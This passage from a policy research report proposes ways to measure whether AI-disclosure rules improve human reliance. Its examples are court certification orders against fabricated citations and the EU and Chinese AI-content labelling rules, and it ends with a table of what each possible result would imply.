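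*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this method on Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. Comparing the two groups would cancel out anything that affected petitions in all four countries.

Researchers could compare courts with and without AI rules. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that individual federal judges in Colorado and Pennsylvania have added certification requirements. Many district courts assign cases largely at random, so researchers could compare filings before these judges with those before colleagues in the same courthouse. After the Tenth Circuit's certificate takes effect on 1 January 2027, they could also compare that court with the other federal appeals courts. Bankruptcy courts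 are less promising. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI* reports that at least three have AI orders or rules and most others rely on an older signature rule, but few incidents had come to light there until recently.

Florida provides a rare test of dropping mandatory disclosure. The Florida Supreme Court notes that the local orders it replaced already included certificates and penalties, so those circuits mainly lost the disclosure requirement in June. State courts elsewhere with unchanged rules would be a better comparison group than the rest of Florida, where the rules changed on the same day.

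In each case, researchers would need to check every citation in every filing, before and after the change, instead of counting only the fabrications that courts noticed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 such court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, so the worldwide fall Henderson reported must have been from a peak within that year. Old filings remain on record, so researchers can check the period before the change years later.

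Software could do most of this work, though imperfectly. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a checker built on GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained errors. A checker built on Claude Opus 4.8 found 63% of the planted errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged contained errors. Newer models may do better, but some false alarms come from gaps in free legal databases, where a missing case can look like an invented one.

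False alarms can make a disclosure rule's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 citations are fabricated, and software catches 84% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones, for a total of 282 flags. If a rule halves the fabrications, the software still flags 241 citations, only 15% fewer.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solved a similar problem when checking 111 million references in scientific papers. It treated the share of unmatched references from before language models became common as ordinary error, and counted only the excess as hallucinations. In the court example, filings from before 2022 would show about 200 flags per 10,000 citations. Subtracting those 200 leaves 82 flags before the rule and 41 after it, which correctly shows that fabrications halved.

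The main threat to comparing courts with and without disclosure rules is that the mix of people filing has changed. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards, and reached 22.3% by late 2025. If the number of unrepresented people grew faster in the courts that adopted rules, fabrications could rise there even if every lawyer became more careful. Researchers should therefore analyse lawyers and unrepresented people separately, which the Federal Judicial Center's case records make possible. The filings may be costly to obtain, because the federal courts' online system charges by the page.

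Researchers would also need to know who used AI without declaring it. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that a detector flagged 18% of a random sample of federal complaints from early 2026 and one in 800 from before 2023. Because the detector raised so few false alarms, comparing flagged filings with declared ones could give a reasonable estimate of compliance.

Checking every filing would also let researchers measure reliance directly. For each fabricated citation, they could record whether the opposing lawyer or the judge noticed it before the ruling. If disclosure helps these readers, the share they notice should rise. A ruling that repeats the fabrication is a clear case of overreliance.

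If 2% of filings contain a fabrication and a rule halves that share, a study would need about 2,300 filings per group to detect the change, or more if the same lawyers file many of them. Texas and California have proposed verification duties, so researchers could plan comparisons there before the rules take effect.

### The European and Chinese start dates

The start of Europe's labelling rules on 2 August 2026 is harder to use. The natural comparison group is people outside the EU who use the same platforms, such as those in Britain. But platforms were already labelling some AI posts before the rules took effect. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all apply labels automatically, and it cites audits from 2025 in which some AI posts had them. If platforms label posts the same way everywhere, British users see the new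 labels too, and the comparison will show no effect even if the labels work. The Act also exempts people who post in a purely personal capacity.

Europe's second date is 2 December, the deadline for older systems to add machine-readable marks. The extension to that date covered no other transparency duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Platforms can use the marks to label more posts, so a sudden increase in labels after that date would provide a cleaner test than August does.

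For either date, researchers would need platform records showing how often people in each country shared posts that fact-checkers later found true or false, and which posts carried labels. Surveys could replace these records only if someone ran them before the rules began.

China's rules applied to the whole country at once, so the only comparison within the country is between platforms that started labelling at different times. According to Jiemian's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*, Bilibili launched its labelling tools in late August 2025, and Kuaishou and Douyin followed in September. That gap is only a few weeks, and companies had known the rules since March (Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025)). A larger problem for this comparison is that platforms also removed or restricted some flagged posts, including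 human work flagged by mistake, so people might believe fewer false posts because they saw fewer of them.

The platforms' detection software might allow a better test. A post that scores just above the cut-off for a "suspected" AI notice should be much like one just below it, so any sharp difference in how people treat the two would probably come from the notice. Only the platforms have those scores, and researchers would also need to know which posts were true.

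### Trials and evaluations already planned

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a registered trial that comes close to providing the needed evidence. It will study how time limits and penalties for wrong answers affect people's use of AI, but not how disclosure affects it.

The EU has scheduled official reviews, but none has to measure reliance. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must report by August 2028 on whether more systems need transparency rules, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. The Act requires it to pay specific attention to regulators' resources, fines, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market, but doesn't mention whether people make better decisions. The AI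 Office will also review the labelling code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Either review could include a reliance trial, and 2028 leaves enough time to run one. Florida's order and amended rule include no evaluation plan.

### What each result would mean

The table covers only whether a rule improves reliance, and it applies to studies large enough to rule out effects that would matter. A legislature might keep a rule that does not improve reliance because it values people's right to know when AI was used.

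| Result | What it would suggest | What to do with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch more errors and reject no more sound work | Disclosure improves judgment | Keep it if the extra time is affordable |
| Reviewers catch more errors but also reject more sound work | Disclosure mainly makes people cautious | Keep it only where a missed error does much more harm than a wrong rejection |
| Reviewers catch more errors in disclosed work and fewer in undisclosed work | The benefit depends on compliance | Enforce it, or replace it with a duty to verify all work |
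| Reviewers take longer but catch no more errors | Disclosure wastes their time | Drop it, or tell reviewers what to check and test again |
| The specific warning works and the use disclosure does not | People need to know what may be wrong | Replace the disclosure with the warning |
| Reviewers catch fewer errors in certified work | People rely on the certificate instead of checking | Keep certificates only if the signers remove more errors than reviewers now miss |
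| Filings contain fewer fabrications, but readers notice the same share | The rule improves the work, not the readers' judgment | Keep the duty to check, and test whether dropping the disclosure changes anything |
| Neither the work nor the decisions change | The rule does not affect reliance | Drop it as a way of improving reliance |
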